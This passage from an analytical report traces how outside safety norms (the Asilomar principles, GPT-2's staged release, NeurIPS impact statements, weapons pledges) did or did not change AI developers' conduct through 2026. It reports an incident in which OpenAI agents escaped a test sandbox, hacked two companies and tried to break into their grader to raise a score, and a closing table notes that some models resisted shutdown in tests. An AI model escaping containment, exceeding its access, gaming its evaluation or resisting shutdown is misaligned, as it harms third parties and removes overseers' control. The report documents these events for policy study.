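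Developers therefore came closer to Race Avoidance in 2026 than before, but mainly by making similar promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedded evaluators, and on 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. But they had no shared rule on when to slow down, and each company decided on its own delays. The developers' published replies referred to the July security breach, faster progress and one another, but none cited the Asilomar principle as a reason.

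### AI that helps to build AI

When FLI adopted the principle on recursive self-improvement, no AI system could do much to design its successor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its own systems. In September OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", but Axios noted that it also raised serious unresolved questions about safety.

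One could still argue that the principle does not yet apply, because it covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve", and a company can say that it designed its model to write software under human direction. Amodei thinks that current AI cannot build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future. He has called this full form of self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". But the principle was meant to control rapid increases in quality, and Amodei's own reason for wanting to slow down is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

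An incident at OpenAI in July showed how hard it can be to control capable agents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei described them as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the system that graded it. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over much of the internet. He also acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic.

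The breach shows that a leading developer could not reliably contain agents of the kind it might use for research. A developer that cannot keep agents inside a test environment can hardly claim strict control over agents that write its training code. The breach was not itself a case of recursive self-improvement, because the agents were taking a test, not designing a better model.

Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The Indian Express reports that the company paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. The newspaper also said the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September, but OpenAI said it had restarted on 28 August. The pause began after the agents had broken into other companies, although under the principle the controls should have been in place before then.

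Anthropic's delay, by contrast, did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during the delay the company moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 others. The company also began to train sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

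Anthropic also introduced a rule aimed at self-improvement. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. He compares the delay to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The delay is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps create the next.

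This rule is much more precise than anything in the Asilomar text, because it specifies a kind of model, a forbidden use and a number of days. It exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. This can be hard to decide, since a better method for finding errors in a model's code may make the next model both safer and more capable. Outside evaluators could check such decisions, but they would need a law to stop a project.

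Some staff doubted that these measures were enough. According to the article that Ya Libnan reprinted, Axios reported shortly before Thanksgiving that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this report in his second essay, and Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

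With the 14-day rule, the norm reached the third stage on the scale, a developer's own commitment, and it may have reached the fourth with the delay in training. Again, Amodei did not present either measure as a way of keeping the Asilomar principle. The worry about self-improving machines is older than the principle, and Amodei could have taken it from MIRI's and FHI's writings, his own company's research, or both. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that FLI's text had any effect.

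### Weapons pledges under pressure

The principle on weapons does not specify who should avoid an arms race. Armed forces buy the weapons, governments decide whether to limit them, and AI developers can at most refuse to supply the technology. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that militaries were already in such a race. He worried about "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians.

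Two promises made in 2018 were more specific. Google's AI principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, though Google still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. In July FLI published a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed it as an organisation, and its three founders signed as individuals. An outside body had thus persuaded a frontier developer to make a written commitment.

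In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of it. Google might therefore have lost the contract anyway, which makes it less clear that withdrawing was a sacrifice. The employees who had protested against its drone work probably influenced the policy more than Asilomar did, because they had threatened to leave and some had resigned.

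In their 2025 post defending the withdrawal of Google's weapons promise, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI. They thus gave a race as a reason for dropping a restriction, as the FHI model would predict. The FLI pledge that DeepMind had signed covers only autonomous weapons, so the change did not by itself break it. Google's reported 2026 agreement with the US Department of War allows autonomous weapons and is much harder to reconcile with the pledge.

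In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist.

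This is the clearest example of a developer following a restriction on weapons to its own disadvantage, since the government penalised Anthropic for refusing. The refusal may do little to prevent an arms race if a rival supplies the same service. Anthropic relied on its own rules about how customers may use its models, and nothing in the reported dispute suggests that it appealed to the Asilomar principle.

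FLI has meanwhile sought action from governments. The usual forum for autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states have discussed them since 2014. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few military powers can block an agreement, much as a small minority could remove a principle at Asilomar. Campaigners against land mines avoided this problem by negotiating their treaty outside the convention.

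In September 2026, after nearly ten years, supporters of a ban were still asking for negotiations to begin. According to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials met in New York that month and called on states to start negotiating a binding agreement at the convention's review conference in November. The institute co-sponsored the meeting with six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others.

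### FLI turns from principles to prohibition

FLI's later appeals also made more specific demands of people who build or worry about AI, and they did not depend on the developers' approval.

| Text | What it calls for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | 23 general expectations about AI | 5,720 |
| FLI's pause letter, 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model | 31,810 |
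| FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | No superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 106,385 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI development | 1,171 near its launch, all from employees of frontier companies |

The signature totals measure different things because anyone could sign FLI's texts, but only laboratory staff could sign *Pacing the Frontier*. A demand for prohibition also attracts people who would not sign a list of research principles. No leading laboratory paused training in response to the 2023 letter, despite its many signatories.

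The change is clearest in the Future of Life Institute's proposals for superintelligence. Under the Common Good principle of 2017, people should develop it only "for the benefit of all humanity". A developer could claim to meet this condition and continue working. In its 2025 statement, the institute instead called for a ban that would make developers wait until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

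FLI also sought support from a different group. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to support an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the political left and right. FLI had needed developers' votes to adopt a principle at Asilomar, but it needed only enough public support for the statement to influence politicians, so it could propose something that the leading companies opposed.

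During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, defended the restrictions Anthropic had chosen for itself, but he did not want them to depend on the company's willingness to keep them. He said that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to turn the limits into law. The same objection applies to the Asilomar principles, which had left even more to the developers' judgement.

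By November Amodei had reached a similar view about enforcement. He wrote in his second essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," and proposed letting the government block training runs and releases. He and FLI still disagreed about whether the law should slow the development of superintelligence or prohibit it. Ya Libnan reported that there was no new law of either kind eleven weeks after his first essay.

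## Norms on publishing dangerous AI research

It is much easier to check whether a laboratory has published something than whether it has cut corners on safety. A norm against publishing dangerous research therefore gave outsiders a rare chance to change conduct in a way anyone could observe. It also went against a strong habit, because AI researchers usually put their papers online for free, often with the code, and the large companies let them.

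### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether publishing AI research openly was good for the world. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question. He noted that companies had selfish reasons to allow publication, since the best young researchers want to build a reputation and a company that forbids them to publish will struggle to hire them.

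In the short term, Bostrom thought, almost any increase in openness was desirable because it spread useful techniques with little downside. He worried about the last stage before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more developers will be near the front and the leader's advantage will be smaller. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A team a year ahead can do this work and still be first, but a team three months ahead has to skip the work or give up its lead. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. FHI's race model describes this trade-off between safety and keeping the lead.

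The effect of openness on safety research is less clear. Bostrom expected safety researchers to publish their work in any case, so general openness would mostly speed up everything else and leave less time to prepare. But developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance, which they test constantly. Outsiders who can examine a system may correct this optimism, and they have less to gain from making the system more powerful.

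Openness also helps people who want to misuse AI, for instance to launch cyberattacks or track down dissidents. Bostrom saw little hope of solving this by withholding only the harmful applications, because most basic AI research has a very wide range of uses.

He concluded that developers should share their safety techniques and be open about their goals, but that openness about code and scientific results could become dangerous later. A laboratory could be open at first and become closed once that danger arose. But one of the main attractions of openness is the assurance that nobody will monopolise AI, and a laboratory that can close whenever it likes does not give that assurance.

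OpenAI was founded to give AI to as many people as possible, which Musk had argued was the best defence against misuse. Within days of the launch in December 2015, the Slate Star Codex blogger objected in an essay called "Should AI Be Open?" that this could hand a dangerous system to the least careful people. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that the essay reached OpenAI's founders. Sutskever responded to it in an email to Musk on 2 January 2016. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly for recruitment, but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

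Outsiders also disagreed with one another. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that the AI safety community was divided. She thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

FHI and CSER then took up a more immediate danger, that criminals or governments would deliberately use AI to do harm. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired a workshop on it in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, six weeks after the Asilomar conference. The 36 listed participants included experts on drones, computer security and the law of war. Seven worked for AI developers, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI and three people from DeepMind.

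The result, a year later, was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). Eleven of its 26 contributors belonged to FHI or CSER, and three to OpenAI. The report covered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. Its examples included attacks with swarms of small drones, targeted propaganda, and automated phishing, in which software writes a convincing personal message to each victim.

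Brundage and colleagues made four general recommendations, two of which were relevant to publication. They said that AI researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and that the field should adopt practices from areas with more experience of dangerous knowledge, such as computer security. In computer security, people who find a flaw in widely used software commonly tell the maker first and publish the details after the maker has had time to fix it.

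They were careful not to propose a rule on what AI researchers should publish. They asked whether it might sometimes be right to delay or withhold a result, and suggested ways of doing so that deserved study:

- **Risk assessment before publication**, at least in especially sensitive areas.
- **Central access**, in which customers use a model through the company that owns it and never get a copy.
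- **Selective sharing** with organisations that have good security and accept certain ethical norms.

They also foresaw that companies might abuse such a norm. They wrote that concerns about misuse should not become an excuse for secrecy "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". In their view, a developer that published less should explain why publicly so that others could judge its reasons.

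### GPT-2

OpenAI tried the idea a year later with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further for their own purposes.

OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) that it would release only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to gain time for discussion before they did.

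In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy for GPT-2 again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, it changed its position to a "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. People now remember the whole process as a staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
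| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected them.

From May, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 privately with outside partners, who studied the risks. Researchers at Cornell University tested how credible people found the model's writing. Readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, so the full model was only slightly more credible than the 774-million version. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute in California showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

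OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, said the company planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It did not specify how much misuse would change the plan. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

This result is hard to interpret. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have discouraged the people who would have been the first to misuse it. Someone who used GPT-2 to write spam would also have had no reason to tell OpenAI.

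### Where the decision came from

OpenAI cited its 2018 Charter and the example of biotechnology and computer security as influences on the decision. In the Charter, it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. Researchers in the other two fields had long argued about responsible publication. OpenAI did not name FHI, CSER or any other outside body as a reason.

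The announcement's contributors suggest a closer connection. Three of its seven authors, Brundage, Clark and Amodei, had also worked on the report on malicious use, and Brundage had since moved from FHI to OpenAI. Two more contributors to the report, Allan Dafoe of FHI and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, commented on drafts of the announcement. Howard (2019) wrote the day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, that the report's lead author had been "heavily involved" in the decision.

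The evidence that an outside norm changed a frontier developer's conduct is therefore better here than for any of the Asilomar principles. OpenAI did roughly what the report had suggested, and some of the same people were responsible for both. But Sutskever's email shows that two years before the report appeared, OpenAI's founders already expected to become less open. The outsiders probably influenced the form of OpenAI's restraint more than its willingness to show any. It also took a former outsider working inside the company to turn a research question into a decision.

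### The reaction from researchers

Many academics disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reports that François Chollet, creator of the widely used software library Keras, and others called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Other critics pointed out that nobody could fully verify OpenAI's results without the model, and that withholding it was at odds with the company's name.

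Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made a more careful argument for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict the first kind, since knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered, whereas almost everyone now knows about Photoshop. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should make the model's abilities as widely known as possible and, if it wanted a short delay, commit to a release date.

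The argument works better for a single fake than for many. OpenAI was worried about cheap text in bulk, and a reader who has learned to distrust everything online is also less likely to believe what is true. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, made the related objection that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

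Howard, who had helped to develop some of the techniques behind such models, could not decide whether the model should be withheld. He estimated that another group could train an equivalent in a month on ten rented servers at about $5,300 each, for a total of roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that if it made mistakes. He thought it valuable that withholding the model would give the public at least a couple of months to prepare. But it would not stop a government that wanted to influence an election, and it would keep the model from small groups that might build defences against it.

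His estimate of the cost was good. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce openly released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September, and Google released one with 11 billion parameters in October.

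Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his own attempt at copying GPT-2, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. In an essay explaining his decision, he wrote that GPT-2 itself mattered less than having accepted safety norms in place before someone built something truly dangerous. His model turned out to be weaker than the original, so he gave up less than he had expected by withholding it. The next year he helped found EleutherAI, which trained large language models and published their weights.

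OpenAI also tried to involve the whole field in the question. In March 2019 it held a dinner with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and charities. Guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish a piece of research. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the dinner in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research*. It did not lead to a review panel with power over real companies.

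FHI's researchers later questioned the comparison with computer security that the report and OpenAI had relied on. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* traces the ideas in the GPT-2 debate to that field. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can fix it and send the repair to every user, but there is no such repair for a society that is easily fooled by fake text. The paper concludes that publication may favour attackers more often in AI than in computer security, so AI researchers need their own rules.

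### MIRI stops publishing by default

Three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, MIRI had adopted a much more restrictive policy than OpenAI's. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to have a clear safety benefit. This reversed the normal practice, in which researchers publish unless they have a reason not to.

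Soares feared that ideas useful for aligning AI would also help others build it faster. He worried too that researchers might avoid whole lines of thought if they had to ask whether each idea was safe to publish, and he thought a rule of keeping their work private would free them from asking.

The policy put MIRI at a disadvantage, because researchers who do not publish find it harder to get other jobs and a charity that keeps its results secret has less to show its donors. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the policy and the start of the annual fundraiser together. MIRI followed the norm despite these disadvantages, which is the fourth stage on the scale, but it was not a developer with a dangerous model to withhold.

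Nobody outside MIRI could tell whether its secrecy prevented any harm. MIRI later gave up on most of this research, so the hidden results may have been of little use to anyone. The secrecy also made MIRI's policy a poor example for other laboratories, which had nothing to examine. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, by contrast, everyone could see what it was withholding and argue about it. No leading developer adopted MIRI's rule.

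### NeurIPS makes researchers write about harm

OpenAI and MIRI could abandon their policies whenever they chose. A conference has power over people who do not work for it, because researchers need to publish there to get jobs and promotions. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is among the most important in machine learning. It builds no AI systems, though in 2020 its general chair worked for Google, and of its four programme chairs, one worked for Facebook and another for DeepMind.

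The idea of using peer review to set publication norms came from academic computer scientists. In March 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues, writing for a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, proposed that reviewers should require authors to discuss their work's negative effects as well as its benefits. Early in 2020 NeurIPS announced that every paper submitted that year had to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. FHI had not proposed the rule, but several of its researchers, with help from Jan Leike of DeepMind, published a guide to writing the statements before the deadline.

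The conference enforced the rule only in part. Authors had to include the section, but they could write that it did not apply to them. Reviewers judged whether it was adequate, but their judgement did not count towards the paper's score. They could separately flag a paper as unethical for ethics specialists to examine. The organisers rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

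Two groups of researchers then studied the statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), by Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos, examined a sample of 300. These statements raised real concerns, including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some suggested ways to reduce the harm. But they varied widely in how specific they were, how certain they sounded, and whether they discussed harms or mainly benefits.

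For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Carolyn Ashurst, Emmie Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all the papers NeurIPS had accepted, about 1,900. They compared how willing authors in different subjects, countries and types of institution were to discuss harms. Their lessons were mostly about the rule itself. NeurIPS had given authors little guidance on writing a good statement and little incentive to do so. Authors gained nothing by describing a serious danger, and might reasonably have feared drawing a reviewer's attention to it.

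In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Authors had to say whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, and answer questions about the limits of their results, whether others could reproduce them, and how they had treated human subjects. They could answer "no" without being rejected for it. The checklist suited the many theoretical papers better, since their authors had often had nothing to say about consequences, and it made ethics part of the ordinary standards of good research. It also required much less thought. Another leading conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, brought back impact statements in 2024, but supplied a stock sentence for authors who felt they had nothing particular to highlight.

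NeurIPS showed that an organization that builds no AI systems can make researchers at every major laboratory follow a rule, and it did so within a few months, far faster than any of the other norms spread. But the rule only required researchers to write a paragraph, not to withhold results. By the time a paper reached reviewers, its authors had often already put it online, and rejecting it then could deny them some prestige but could not undo its release. A company that cared more about its product than about academic credit could also avoid the conference.

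### Secrecy as a business model

Central access was the part of the norm that lasted, and it was also profitable. In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, as a paid service and did not release the weights. It said that selling access would fund its research, that the model was too large for most people to run, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service.

Safety and commerce became even harder to separate when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI published no details of the model's size, its training data or how it was built, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. OpenAI's explanation closely resembled the excuse that Brundage and colleagues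 had warned against, except that OpenAI admitted the commercial motive.

Developers who meant to release model weights gradually found it difficult to keep control of them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days. In 2023, Facebook's parent company, Meta, gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the weights appeared on a public forum within about a week. Meta published the next version openly.

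Companies that release weights also have business reasons for doing so. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at reasoning, and quickly became famous around the world.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Altman had postponed them the month before for extra safety tests, because weights cannot be recalled once they are released. OpenAI's staff retrained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and the company released the models after concluding that even this version stayed below its own danger threshold. Brundage and colleagues had suggested this kind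 of risk assessment before publication in their 2018 report, and here it delayed a product. OpenAI still did the testing and made the decision itself, although it asked outside experts to review its methods.

A developer's motives are easiest to judge when caution conflicts with profit. Keeping a model's weights secret costs a company very little if it can still sell access, but withholding a finished model from sale costs it revenue. By that standard, safety was at least part of the motive in 2026, when OpenAI initially released GPT-6 Astra only to a limited group and Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Both companies gave up sales, though they could still benefit from using the models internally.

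The developer also decides who belongs to the limited group. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford University, proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2, and developers were still choosing theirs five years after the Stanford proposal.

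## What the record says about norms without safety-minded builders

Developers chose their own testers and boards and usually decided for themselves how to interpret the norms that outsiders proposed, but their choices differed. Fear of advanced AI motivated some of the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, but not the founders of Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. Comparing the two groups gives a rough test of whether safety norms depend on safety-minded builders.

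### What each view predicts

If outsiders can set norms with argument, meetings and grants alone, a developer's founding motives should make little difference. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu should have adopted the norms about as often as DeepMind and OpenAI did, and should sometimes have kept them even when doing so was against their interests.

If AI safety norms depend on safety-minded builders, most adoption should be at DeepMind and OpenAI, while other developers endorse the norms without adopting them. If there is also a race to the top, rivals should later copy those two laboratories.

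Wide uptake would be strong evidence that outsiders can set norms without safety-minded builders, because the opposing view gives no reason to expect it. Clustering around sympathetic founders would be weaker evidence that norms need such builders, since even very persuasive outsiders would probably win over those founders first. Suppose, for illustration, that clustering has a 90% chance of appearing if norms need builders and a 70% chance if they don't. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely and then saw clustering should give the builders' view a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

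### Two surveys of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to find every active AGI project and record its attitude to safety. It identified 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72.

The researchers read papers, websites and press articles about each project and sorted its engagement with AGI safety into four classes. An "active" project had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe. A "moderate" one acknowledged the problem but had no such efforts, and a "dismissive" one called the concern mistaken. The fourth class was for projects that had published too little to judge, so some of them may have worked on safety privately.

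For 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found many projects that the first survey had missed, so they redid the 2017 count as well.

| Engagement with safety | 45 projects found in 2017 | 70 projects now known to have been active in 2017 | 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
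| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No clear position | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The share of active projects rises from 23% in the second column to 25% in the third, a gain of two projects. This is a fairer comparison than the one between the first and last columns, where the apparent fall from 29% to 25% comes from the wider search, which added many small companies. The Asilomar principles, OpenAI's Charter and the argument over GPT-2 all date from these years, and most AGI projects showed little sign of their influence.

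The standard for "active" was also low. Cyc, a Texan project that had been encoding common-sense knowledge since 1984, qualified because its commercial partner advertised that the software could justify its conclusions. Another company qualified by describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no clear position at AIBrain, even though its chief scientist, Steve Omohundro, had written the original paper on AI drives. They did not count his work because he had not done it for AIBrain.

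The outsiders' ideas had at least reached some of these projects. A co-founder of the Swiss company NNAISENSE proposed a safety project to FLI. But the Australian group Cerenaut wrote that organisations such as MIRI might do more harm than good by distracting from the damage AI was already doing.

Sixteen of the 18 active projects in 2020 were neither DeepMind nor OpenAI, but this supports the outsiders' view less than it appears to, because some of the sixteen may have been safety-minded builders themselves. Big Mother, for instance, was a British non-profit started in 2018 to build a "maximally-safe" superintelligence. Most AGI projects were also tiny, and 30 of the 72 had about five full-time staff or fewer. Norms accepted by such small groups do not restrain anyone near the frontier.

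The large technology companies fit the builders' view much better. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed DeepMind and OpenAI as active on safety and Facebook's project, CommAI, as moderate, because Facebook had helped found the Partnership on AI but CommAI itself did nothing on safety. They found no clear position at Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent.

Ambition could explain this just as well as fear. DeepMind and OpenAI existed to build AGI. It was a sideline at the other four companies, and a laboratory that doesn't expect to build AGI has little reason to work on making it safe. Baum had found that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. By 2020 the gap was modest if moderate projects are counted too, with 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects active or moderate, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones.

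The surveys also recorded whether projects had code openly available online. In the recount for 2017, 32 of 70 did, and in 2020, 33 of 72 did, or 46% both times. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the debate about publication norms had not yet had a significant impact on the field. But few of these projects had anything dangerous to withhold, so their openness shows little about how they would have treated a powerful model.

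### Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out Google Brain because it worked mainly on narrower kinds of AI, but it is still the most useful comparison with DeepMind. Google owned both, and only DeepMind had founders who feared AGI. Three of Google Brain's staff helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. But the lab never had a group like DeepMind's for controlling very capable systems, and two of the three, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, had moved to OpenAI by the end of 2018. Part of the clustering at DeepMind and OpenAI therefore came from people who cared about safety moving to labs where managers cared about it too.

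The companies without safety-minded founders were less consistent about publication. In January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters, but held it back, citing concerns about safety and bias. Three months later Facebook released a chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters, including the weights. Yet the previous summer, Facebook's researchers and their partners at Carnegie Mellon University had kept the code for Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, private, partly because people could have used it to cheat online. In February 2020 Microsoft announced a language model eleven times the size of GPT-2 and let only a small group of academics try it.

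These decisions came after OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, so supporters of the builders' view can argue that the companies were imitating OpenAI. The companies also gave up little, since Google and Microsoft had commercial reasons to keep their models to themselves and Facebook had no plans to sell a poker program.

Baidu left the thinnest record. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2018 that the highest principle of AI was to be safe and controllable, and that year Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI. It left in 2020, citing the cost of membership. An outside body did penalise Baidu in 2015, although not over safety. The academics who ran ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, found that a Baidu team had tested its system at least 200 times through some 30 accounts, far more often than the rules allowed. They barred Baidu for a year, and the company dismissed the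 team's leader.

The outsiders' best evidence from these companies comes from face recognition. Early in 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The products misclassified less than 1% of light-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified 35% of dark-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within seven months, and Microsoft's error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 21% to under 2%.

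Campaigners then asked for restraint as well as accuracy, and in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, they got some from three companies. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon stopped selling it to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell it to American police departments until there was a national law governing it. None of the three had safety-minded founders, and each turned away customers. Face recognition was a small part of their business, and the protests made selling it embarrassing, but these concessions went further than anything MIRI, FHI or FLI obtained from the same companies.

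The kind of harm probably explains the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure a fault in a product that was already on sale, and everyone could understand whom it harmed. A similarly short causal chain helped the campaigners against land mines. Nobody could test a superintelligence in 2018, so anyone who warned about one needed listeners who were already willing to take a theoretical argument seriously, as the people in charge of DeepMind and OpenAI were.

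### The norms side by side

For each norm, the table below lists the first frontier developer to practice it or commit to it, and the highest stage the norm has reached on the five-step scale: stated (1), endorsed (2), written into a developer's commitments (3), followed to the developer's disadvantage (4), enforced (5).

| Norm | Proposer | First developer to adopt it | Safety-minded? | Highest stage | State in 2026 |
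|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems should accept correction and shutdown | FHI and MIRI | OpenAI | Yes | 3 | In OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models, though some models have resisted in tests |
| Developers should do safety research | MIRI, FHI and FLI | DeepMind and OpenAI | Yes | 3 | Common, but each company decides how much |
| A separate board should control very powerful AI | DeepMind's founders; later Altman | DeepMind | Yes | 3 | A committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, under terms agreed with two states |
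| A developer should stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes | 3 | Missing from OpenAI's new principles; the Charter is still online |
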